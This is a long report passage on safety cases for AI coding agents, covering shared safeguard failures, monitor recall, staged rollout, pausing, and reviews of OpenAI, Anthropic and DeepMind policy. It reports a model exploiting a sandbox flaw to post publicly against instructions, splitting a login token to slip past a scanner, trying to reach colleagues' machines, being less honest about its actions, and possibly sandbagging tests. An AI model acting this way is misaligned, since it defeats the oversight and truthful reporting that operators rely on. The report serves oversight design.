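Safeguards can also weaken together while each one works as designed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in the internal use of coding agents. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk organisation SaferAI, modelled a generic frontier developer from public documents and assumed it had monitoring, human code review, sandboxes and access controls. They then asked how its staff could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

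They applied three methods of hazard analysis from other dangerous industries. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a description of who controls what is complete. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that become unsafe, for example by coming too late. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that builds up from the ordinary variability of people and systems.

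Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found four responsibilities with no named owner in the public record:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal duties in California
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

They also found a named role that can widen deployment before an audit, but none that can narrow it. They claim only that an outsider can't tell whether anyone at the companies has that authority. This is still a serious gap for a safety case, because the figure for timely response is based on the assumption that somebody has the authority to stop the agent.

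One scenario identified using STPA is a stop command that arrives after the harm. This happens either because the decision procedure takes too long or because the warning waits in a queue before it reaches anyone. OpenAI's slow shutdown of a training run in September fits the first explanation.

The FRAM results bear most directly on the calculation. In the generic company, the same policies shape how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and when the monitor raises an alert. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, while the number of code changes grows and the review rules stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but they all reduce the safety margin. At the invented company, a drop of five percentage points in each of coverage, recall and timely response would give

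0.949 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

so 27 attempts in 100 would get past the monitor instead of 15. No single figure has changed enough to alarm anybody.

A change of model has a similar effect, but immediately. In its first session, the agent already behaves differently, but the monitor is still calibrated to the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues note that this can happen when staff get a new model before its tests are complete or before anyone has adapted the monitor.

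Human review also depends partly on the agent. The agent submits an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads it tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The invented company's monitor also reads the agent's reasoning, so one misleading account could mislead both the reviewer and the monitor. Asking reviewers to look at the code first would remove some of this dependence. Over time, the agent's code and tests also become the standard by which everyone judges its next work.

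Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how developers say they operate, and haven't confirmed that these effects occur in practice. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. The team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and discarded one about data leaks because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. Developers can best use these findings as a list of possible problems to check against their own records.

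### Recording what could defeat the case

Each shared fault is a defeater for the claim that the safeguards fail separately. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, proposes recording defeaters in the case, along with how each was handled. Confidence in the case should then depend on how many serious defeaters its authors have considered and dealt with. A case with no recorded defeaters should worry a reviewer, because it probably means nobody looked for any.

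*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which somebody states the defeater and gathers evidence for and against it. The claim stands if the evidence refutes the defeater, but if the evidence sustains it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until the defeater is refuted or the developer makes that change, the claim and every claim above it, including the top claim, count as unsupported. The developer may also accept a minor doubt as residual after assessing its risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that assessing the risk is hard for new kinds of attack, since nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined.

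*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with its rationale, its underlying assumption and its severity. The invented company's record for the shared administrator account might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defeater | One administrator account controls the sandbox hosts and the monitor's settings. |
| Claim affected | The monitor stops 85% of escapes. |
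| Rationale | An audit of accounts found the same login on both systems. |
| Underlying assumption | An agent that controls a host can copy the password from it. |
| Severity | Unstopped escapes could rise from 0.15 to 1 a year. |
| Status | Sustained. The company has split the account, and the red team will now attack from a captured host. |

Until the red team finishes, the company has to use a value of 1 in its calculation. The rationale matters even more when the company dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer needs to see why the company did so and judge whether the reason still holds.

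No agreed list of defeaters exists. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) derives categories from published safety cases, but leaves testing them with users to later work. The checklist by Barrett and colleagues includes two questions that are especially useful for a modular case: whether any claim relies on the conclusion it is meant to support, and whether the assumptions of separate safety cases are compatible.

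The coding agent's case fails the first of these. Its containment module assumes that the monitor will notice failed escapes, and its monitoring module assumes that containment keeps the agent away from the logs. Neither module shows that the two together would survive an attack on both. The company can remove this circular dependence by keeping the logs on a write-once system that the agent could not alter even after an escape, and by testing directly that the agent cannot alter them.

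### The dispute over numerical confidence

The total of 5.5 incidents a year estimates the harm if the argument is right. A board also needs to know how likely the argument is to be right, and specialists disagree about whether to express this as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that shows why it matters:

*R* = *P* × *R*(right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong)

*P* is the probability that the argument is correct, and the other two terms are the risk if it is right and if it is wrong. Suppose the company improves its safeguards until the argument supports 0.5 incidents a year, and expects 20 a year if the argument is wrong. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is

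0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.45 incidents a year

Most of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To get below one incident a year, the company would need to be more than 97% confident in the argument. The effect is much stronger for catastrophes. If the limit is one in ten million and the company is 99% confident in the argument, the overall risk exceeds the limit when the risk under a mistaken argument is above one in 100,000.

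Such high confidence is difficult to justify. Barrett and colleagues applied the calculation to a small part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in that claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. By the same logic, 95% confidence in each of the five modules guarantees only 75% confidence in a top claim that needs all of them.

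Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use because it nearly always gives a very low result and penalises an author for adding detail. Their newer method combines subclaims according to how they relate. If two subclaims remove doubt in different ways and are independent, as with the two monitors, the assessor multiplies the remaining doubts. If each covers a separate hazard, the assessor takes a weighted average. The older method remains appropriate for a chain of steps that must all succeed, such as the seven-day response. The newer method is an improvement, but the assessor must know how far the subclaims overlap, and common-cause failures make that uncertain.

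The case against quantifying confidence comes mainly from a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). It reviewed 12 techniques. Most of the proposals relied on an example in which the technique gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway found examples in which nine of the 12 gave implausible ones. When they cut confidence that a hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the confidence in the system's safety calculated with one technique fell only from about 90% to 86%. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

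Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything. This handles the extreme example but leaves the hardest part of the work to human judgement. They also accept that numbers can mislead, and cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates despite the engineers' concerns about the seals. But words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Even a rough number reveals such a disagreement and lets an assessor see which weak claim would change the decision.

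*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) takes a qualitative approach and applies it to a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write product code. The people who write the safety case list its simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision. The decision-maker then writes a statement about their own understanding, backed by tests of whether they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. In the example, a board member might have to predict what happens to the annual total if the agent and the monitor share a password.

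Testing whether decision-makers understand a safety case would help guard against a polished case that none of them understands. This danger is growing now that AI can draft safety cases. So far, Barrett and colleagues have only devised the tests and haven't tried them on a decision-maker. A board member could also understand a case well and still accept too much risk, because the method sets no limit on risk.

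For the coding agent, the company should use numbers for what it has counted, such as escapes, missed alerts and successful attacks. It should describe its confidence in the whole argument in words, list the open defeaters alongside, and use percentages there mainly to find out which doubts matter. Multiplying five teams' guesses into one figure for the board would add little, and the current decision doesn't need that figure because even the best estimate exceeds the limit when every assumption in the case is granted.

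## Staged rollout and upkeep of the case

The coding agent's safety case fails for 200 engineers, but on the company's cautious figures it holds for about 16% of planned use, or 160,000 sessions a year, roughly what 32 engineers would run (the company's numbers are illustrative). The company can therefore let a few engineers use the agent while it improves its code review, as long as it can tell whether the agent is causing problems and can withdraw the agent if needed.

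The staged-rollout module must show that access widens only as fast as evidence accumulates, and that the company can reverse a problem it finds at one stage. It also covers upkeep, which means reopening the case when one of its assumptions changes. Upkeep is easy to neglect because people write a safety case to get a decision and tend to lose interest once they have it.

### From the sandbox to general release

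Early safety policies put the main safety check before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this is too late, because an agent in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company before the check takes place. OpenAI has since moved its first check earlier. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI now makes explicit safety assessments before training runs that it expects to raise capabilities significantly, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*.

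OpenAI's post of November 2026 divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. In internal deployment it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and in external deployment it has to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. Internal deployment could mean use by ten volunteers or by a whole workforce, so a safety case needs finer steps. The table lists gates the invented company might set. The last two rows would apply only if the company sold the agent.

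| Stage | Evidence due before it starts | Safeguard relied on most | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A safety case for the training run, and escape tests of its sandbox | Containment | Heads of research and safety |
| Limited internal use (10 volunteers) | Capability, control and alignment results for this version, and a working monitor | Monitoring of whole sessions | Head of safety |
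| Wider internal use (about 30 engineers, later 200) | The volunteers' record, a review of every alert, and timed stopping drills | Alignment, with monitoring behind it | The executive who owns the risk |
| Selected outside users | Misuse tests, checks on who the users are, and a route for alerts from customers | Vetting of users, and blocking of dangerous requests | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group |
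| General release | The selected users' record, and attacks on the blocking safeguards by outsiders | Blocking and monitoring at scale | Company leadership, with the board informed |

The main safeguard changes because each expansion of access weakens the previous safeguard. Once the agent can use the company's chat and source code, a sandbox no longer isolates it from most of what matters, and once strangers can use the agent, the company can't rely on its users being honest employees. Three hundred failed attempts to escape the sandbox are therefore good evidence at the first gate but nearly irrelevant at the last.

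OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. For training runs, the September guidelines call for several senior managers to review the case, each with a veto.

Before the volunteers start, the invented company writes down which results would lead it to give more engineers access and which would lead it to return the agent to the sandbox. If it decided this after seeing the results, engineers who had come to like the agent would probably find any result good enough.

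### How much a clean record proves

In about ten weeks the ten volunteers run 10,000 sessions, and nobody finds a harmful attempt. The upper 95% bound on the attempt rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

The case assumes one attempt per 10,000 sessions. Ten clean weeks are compatible with three times as many attempts and serious incidents as the company planned for. Confirming the assumed rate takes about 30,000 clean sessions.

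That figure assumes that every attempt comes to light. If the monitor sees and flags only 90% of them, some sessions that look clean are not, and the company needs

3 / (0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 33,000 sessions

The number rises further if the monitor is worse or if an attempt turns up.

| Attempts found | Sessions needed if all attempts come to light | If 90% do | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,000 | 50,000 |
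| 1 | 47,000 | 53,000 | 79,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 70,000 | 105,000 |

The lower rows matter because a clean record is unlikely if the assumption is only just true. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one attempt in 30,000 sessions. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance of a clean run would be about 74%. The company should decide in advance whether one attempt ends the trial or extends it to 47,000 sessions. The extension raises the chance of wrongly passing an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 5% to nearly 8%. Restarting the count after each attempt would be much worse, because the company would eventually get a clean run.

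The company can use the same arithmetic to decide how fast to widen access. Its cautious figures imply that about 6.2% of attempts end in a serious incident. After 10,000 clean sessions and with 90% detection, the bound on the attempt rate is 3.3 in 10,000, so the expected number of incidents stays below one a year up to

1 / (0.00033 × 0.062) ≈ 48,000 sessions a year

This is about what the ten volunteers already run, so the record doesn't yet justify admitting anyone else. After 33,000 clean sessions the limit is about 160,000 a year, or 32 engineers. In general, the record supports yearly use of about five times the number of clean sessions so far, which would let the company double its users about every eleven weeks if the record stayed clean. (The two bounds hold together with only 90% confidence.)

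Before the first session the company has no record, so the volunteers' gate depends on the assumed attempt rate. The small number of sessions limits the harm if that rate is wrong. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the first 10,000 sessions would produce about ten attempts and 0.6 serious incidents.

All of this assumes that the next users resemble the previous ones. Volunteers are probably more careful and more honest than the average engineer, so the company should pick the next group at random. The company also can't replace the control evaluation with a record of use without serious incidents. Showing that fewer than one session in a million ends in a serious incident would take three million sessions without one, which is three years of full use. Even a long record without incidents is weak evidence about an agent that is waiting for wider access before it acts.

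### What reopens the case

The company lists the events after which it must reopen the case and assigns someone to watch for each. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.

| Trigger | What it unsettles in the coding agent's case |
|---|---|
| A new checkpoint | The capability results, the monitor's recall, the escape and control results, and the record of clean sessions |
| A new tool or permission | The containment map, and every control trial run without it |
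| Better elicitation | The capability results, and the escape tests that used the weaker method |
| A security flaw | The layer that contains the flawed software, and anything that relies on that layer |
| An incident | The assumed attempt rate, and the claim for the safeguard that should have stopped it |
| An expired assumption | Whatever relied on it, for example a control result past its date, or a limit on sessions that the engineers have exceeded |

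Better elicitation is the easiest trigger to miss because nothing about the agent has changed. The invented company's testers increased successes from 0 in 50 to 6 in 50 with the same underlying model by raising the token limit and adding a debugger. An outsider could publish a prompting method with a similar effect next month, and the company would have to notice the publication.

A trigger shouldn't require certainty. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cyber, and it confirmed this more than three weeks later. In the meantime OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement from reinforcement learning and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools.

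Security notices aren't a sufficient trigger either. While testing its rebuilt defences in the autumn, OpenAI found that attackers could run their own code through a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but that nobody knew then that the bug was a security problem, and no new version came out. A company that installed every release promptly would still have been running the flawed version.

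The case must also state what happens between the trigger and the new evidence, because otherwise the agent keeps running until somebody reopens the case. At the invented company, a new version of the agent goes to the ten volunteers while everyone else stays on the old one, and all sessions stop if a flaw is found in the sandbox.

This arrangement is harder to maintain when new versions are frequent. If the company trains one every two months, 30 engineers produce only about 25,000 sessions before the next arrives, too few to confirm the assumed rate. The company can skip some versions, or it can argue that the old version's record still applies because the new version behaves like the old one. That argument needs its own evidence, since a new version can be less aligned than the one before it.

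### Pausing and rolling back

A pause stops activity while people find out what is wrong. Some pauses have to be automatic because people hesitate. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's training jobs now stop by themselves if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

A rollback returns users to an earlier version or a narrower stage. The company can do this only if it has kept the earlier version and the monitor settings it tested with that version. If it has since tuned the monitor to the new agent, nobody has measured the retuned monitor's recall on the old one.

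Withdrawing the agent also leaves its work in place. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove the effects (IT之家). For the coding agent, this means tracing the code that engineers accepted. Suppose they accept one change for every five sessions. After the volunteers' first ten weeks, there are 2,000 changes, which take 500 hours to recheck at 15 minutes each. After a year of full use, there are 200,000, which would take 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of work for one person. The company can realistically undo the agent's work only in the early stages, and only if it labels each change with the version that wrote it.

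A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer roll the model back. Anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, log its use or stop a session. Users can also train the refusals out of the model. In July 2025, Altman explained a delay to OpenAI's open model by saying that released weights can't be recalled, as Liberal.gr reported in *Techcrunch - OpenAI*. A safety case for open weights therefore can't rely on containment, monitoring or control by the developer. For severe harms it must rely mostly on an inability argument, which has to hold against users who fine-tune the model and elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet. The triggers still apply, but when one occurs the developer can only warn people.

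Buhl and colleagues distinguish releasing weights from giving access through an API, where users send requests to a model on the developer's servers. After a general release through an API, the developer can still switch the model off, but it can't take back exploits or advice that users already have.

### Four decisions at OpenAI

#### The long-running model

OpenAI's model for long tasks, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, failed in limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. In one evaluation, it had to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions told participants to submit publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login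 token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it where the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

While access was paused, OpenAI wrote new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. A new monitor could pause a session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI then restored only limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

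A small first stage worked here roughly as it should, but it didn't make everything reversible. Although OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

The evidence for reopening access is also open to challenge. OpenAI judged all the actions that the new safeguards missed in its replay to be of low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill if it had not timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. Mowshowitz wants an attempt to count as an incident even if something prevents it. That seems the better rule for a gate, because the next version may succeed and because the early stages are meant to measure the attempt rate.

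#### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI paused twice after incidents in which its agents reached the internet. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the jobs one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first. Safety and alignment work had priority. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run was delayed until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

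Reviewing jobs individually is slow, but it avoids having to pause or resume them all together. Each job has its own tools and network routes, so evidence that one is safe may not apply to another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that the higher standards caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research.

The second pause followed the incident of 20 September and ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It first fixed the weaknesses its red-teaming agents had found in the research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no way for its agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors.

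That statement allows for routes that are hard to exploit, and for easy ones that the monitor would notice. The easy ones are acceptable only if somebody responds quickly to the alert, and on 20 September nobody did. OpenAI had improved its shutdown systems as well as its monitoring, so the restart may have been justified. But the statement doesn't give the number of attempts, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a bound on the escape rate.

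#### Restricted cyber access for Astra

OpenAI staged GPT-6 Astra's rollout by capability as well as by user. When it designated the model Critical in cyber on 1 September, it planned to make Astra available soon but limit advanced security work to a small group of alpha testers. It would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

One model therefore had two operational contexts, and each needs its own argument. For ordinary users, OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers that detect cyber abuse, and a stricter policy for accounts that it considers higher-risk. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left fewer for the other safeguards to stop. For the testers, who need the capabilities that these safeguards block, the argument depends much more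 on who they are and how well they guard their accounts.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at first, and it plans to loosen them as it calibrates them. Each loosening changes the conditions of the safety case, so it should go through a gate like any other widening, though it would be easy to treat as a routine product adjustment.

#### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra did not pass the pre-release gate. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in the company interview that Mowshowitz quotes. The model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to do further training on the same base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

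The decision is evidence that OpenAI's release gate can reject a model, which outsiders can't learn from a series of approvals. It is weaker evidence that the gate would do so under heavy commercial pressure. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a current flagship to sell, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that customers would love and that failed only on safety would be a harder test.

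### Reports on a calendar

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has relied less on gates since version 3.0 of February 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes threats, evidence and safeguards across its models. It compares a model with the last report when it releases the model, or, for an internal model, within 30 days of realising that the comparison is needed. Anthropic still produces capability assessments and model cards.

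Periodic reports help with upkeep because they require Anthropic to review all of its models together at regular intervals, including internal models and those for which no single event has triggered a review. The August report, whose misalignment chapter METR reviewed, is part of this series. But a regular schedule is a poor substitute for a check that can block a release. Mowshowitz points out that models now come out about every two months, so a full report may arrive after the release it should have informed. The comparison made at release partly addresses this problem, but he finds nothing in the policy that would stop a release if the comparison went badly.

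Version 3.0 also dropped the pledge to hold back models whose safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". It still intends to hold back if it is in the lead, and to at least match competitors that have strong safeguards. Version 3.0 also replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument, which Anthropic admits leaves flexibility. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had said that such policies aim to force companies to reduce risks, to test practices, and to build consensus about the dangers. He thinks version 3.0 largely preserves these aims.

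Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks the old levels were valuable because they bound Anthropic to act even when acting became expensive, or at least to admit that it hadn't. He expects a company to usually convince itself that a release is acceptable if the release matters enough to it. He also worries that a company that no longer plans to pause may lose the practical ability to do so. The forecaster Peter Wildeford says voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, while it is ahead, doesn't at least match the rules it recommends for the whole industry.

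Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes its place. The weakness is that Anthropic itself judges when the exception applies. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar exception that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A reviewer can at least check whether OpenAI made the public acknowledgement.

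Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic had decided by December 2026 to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

### A gate for every developer

If competition makes companies reluctant to pause, they could all agree to pause at the same capability thresholds. OpenAI proposed this on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want adjustable limits on how far AI surpasses people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Shared standards would keep a careful developer from falling behind, and Altman and Brockman cite the real competitive disadvantage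 caused by OpenAI's own September pause. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives each actual next token the probability *p*ᵢ, then

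perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and a developer can do it during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent. A perplexity threshold could therefore work as an early gate.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other splits it into 150, the figure is 2², or 4, although the two models predict the passage equally well. The companies could fix this by agreeing on a test text and calculating perplexity per character. Pachocki also concedes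 that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which is a harder problem. Two models built on the same base model could then fall on the same side of a threshold even if further training had made one of them far more dangerous. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to help establish a shared measure, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

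The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Without enforcement, a developer that suspected a rival of ignoring a threshold would face the same choice Anthropic faced when it dropped its pledge.

OpenAI is more specific about what a developer should have to show at the first threshold. It says the criteria should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This seems a sensible place to start, since so much of the evidence at later gates comes from the monitor. The invented company's monitor catches 90% of planted harm when it can read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it can't. At 60%, the company needs 50,000 clean sessions instead of 33,000 to confirm the same attempt rate. A shared standard would have to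 specify how to measure such figures and what figure is good enough for a developer to continue. OpenAI's post specifies neither.

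## Internal challenge and outside review

Everyone who has worked on the coding agent's safety case so far is employed by the company that wants to use the agent. They can be honest and still miss things, because they have spent months describing the system in one way. Before the company relies on the case, people who didn't write it should look for flaws in it. Colleagues can start at once and see all the evidence, but they report to the same managers as the people who wrote the case. Outside reviewers don't report to those managers, but they usually see only what the company shows them.

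### Dissents and vetoes

According to Mowshowitz's outline, OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs include audits, approval by senior leaders and "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down how it happened. Many people find this easier than telling a colleague that the work has a flaw.

At the invented company, an engineer from outside the agent's team has a week and access to all the evidence to write the dissent. The system can't pass the gate until the module authors have answered each objection in writing, either with evidence against it or with a change to the system. If they would rather accept the risk, the executive who owns it must sign for it.

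The written answer matters because executives can easily put off an informal warning. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article that also appeared in DT Next under this title, describes one such warning. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers had found. He also said OpenAI recognises "a need to move faster".

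A channel for reports does little if nobody has to reply to them. Pointing to a release date doesn't address the objection that nobody is monitoring the tests. Under the fictional company's rule, the executives could still have gone ahead, but one of them would have had to sign a statement accepting unmonitored tests.

Senior leaders decide after the dissenting arguments have been answered. IT之家 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines a case goes to the research lead or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each reviewer should be able to veto the run. This fits the burden of proof in a safety case, since one unconvinced leader can stop the work. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

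Leaders close to one another in the hierarchy may not judge independently. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's safety teams now answer to a vice-president of research and safety, the second time in less than two years that the company has put its safety organisation under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models. Integration probably helps safety staff spot problems early, but it also means that a head of safety may have to veto a training run that their own manager wants.

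The rules are looser for OpenAI's decisions about whether a model's combined protections suffice at each stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, according to OpenAI's November post, and a board committee may oversee them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that this committee supposedly has effective power to halt a release. The committee would struggle to use that power well if unresolved objections never reached it, so the invented company sends them to its board automatically.

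An auditor checks only whether the evidence exists and supports the safety case's claims. The invented company's auditor picks ten claims at random and traces each to the raw logs or transcripts. If the evidence for a fifth of all claims were missing or didn't support them, the auditor would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of picking at least one such claim. These numbers, like all the company's numbers, are illustrative.

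People can also follow all of these rules without meaning it. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn of 2026. Robinson thinks the industry has to look beyond particular rules and laws to its culture. One rough test of culture is to count how many dissents have led to a change. Twenty in a row without a change would suggest that dissent is being ignored.

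### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. An outside team examined that argument in unusual detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), testing it as if a deployment depended on it.

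DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need two skills to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get round oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its surroundings. DeepMind then claimed, from poor results on its own test tasks, that the model lacked at least one of them. With *H* for severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for situational awareness, the argument is:

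*H* → (*S* and *A*)

not (*S* and *A*)

therefore not *H*

The argument is valid, and even if the tests are wrong about stealth, its conclusion still holds as long as the model lacks situational awareness. But a model that sandbagged could have done so in both sets of tests, in which case both results could be wrong. Testing also doesn't reduce the doubt about the opening premise, that severe harm requires both skills.

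Barrett's team criticised the safety case, but also found it clearer than most public safety arguments and unusually open about what might defeat it. They commended DeepMind for publishing its tests.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though for some it was their first safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

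After studying the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation and Assurance 2.0, the members read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Their combined lists contained many of the problems that the later work confirmed. Reading separately is an easy way to guard against groupthink. For example, if each reader has a 40% chance of noticing a given flaw, the chance that at least one of six independent readers notices it is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. Six people who follow whoever speaks first may do little better than 40%.

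The team then divided the work. Two members checked every step of the logic, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's findings. Others modelled the system, weighed the evidence or searched for counterexamples. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify the deployment. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the authors' confirmation bias.

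The team also worked out its own set of pathways to severe harm, to compare with DeepMind's. In some, the model causes the harm directly, while in others, which the team calls precursor pathways, today's model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. Today's model can weaken defences without any bad intent, for example because staff come to rely on it too much.

A precursor pathway is easy to miss in the coding agent's case. The agent has no access to the monitor's code, so the containment map shows no arrow from the agent to the monitor. But an engineer on the monitoring team who uses the agent for other work could copy one of the agent's functions into the monitor by hand. An outside reviewer may think of this if they start from a blank page, but probably won't if they start from the company's list of five harms.

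### What they found

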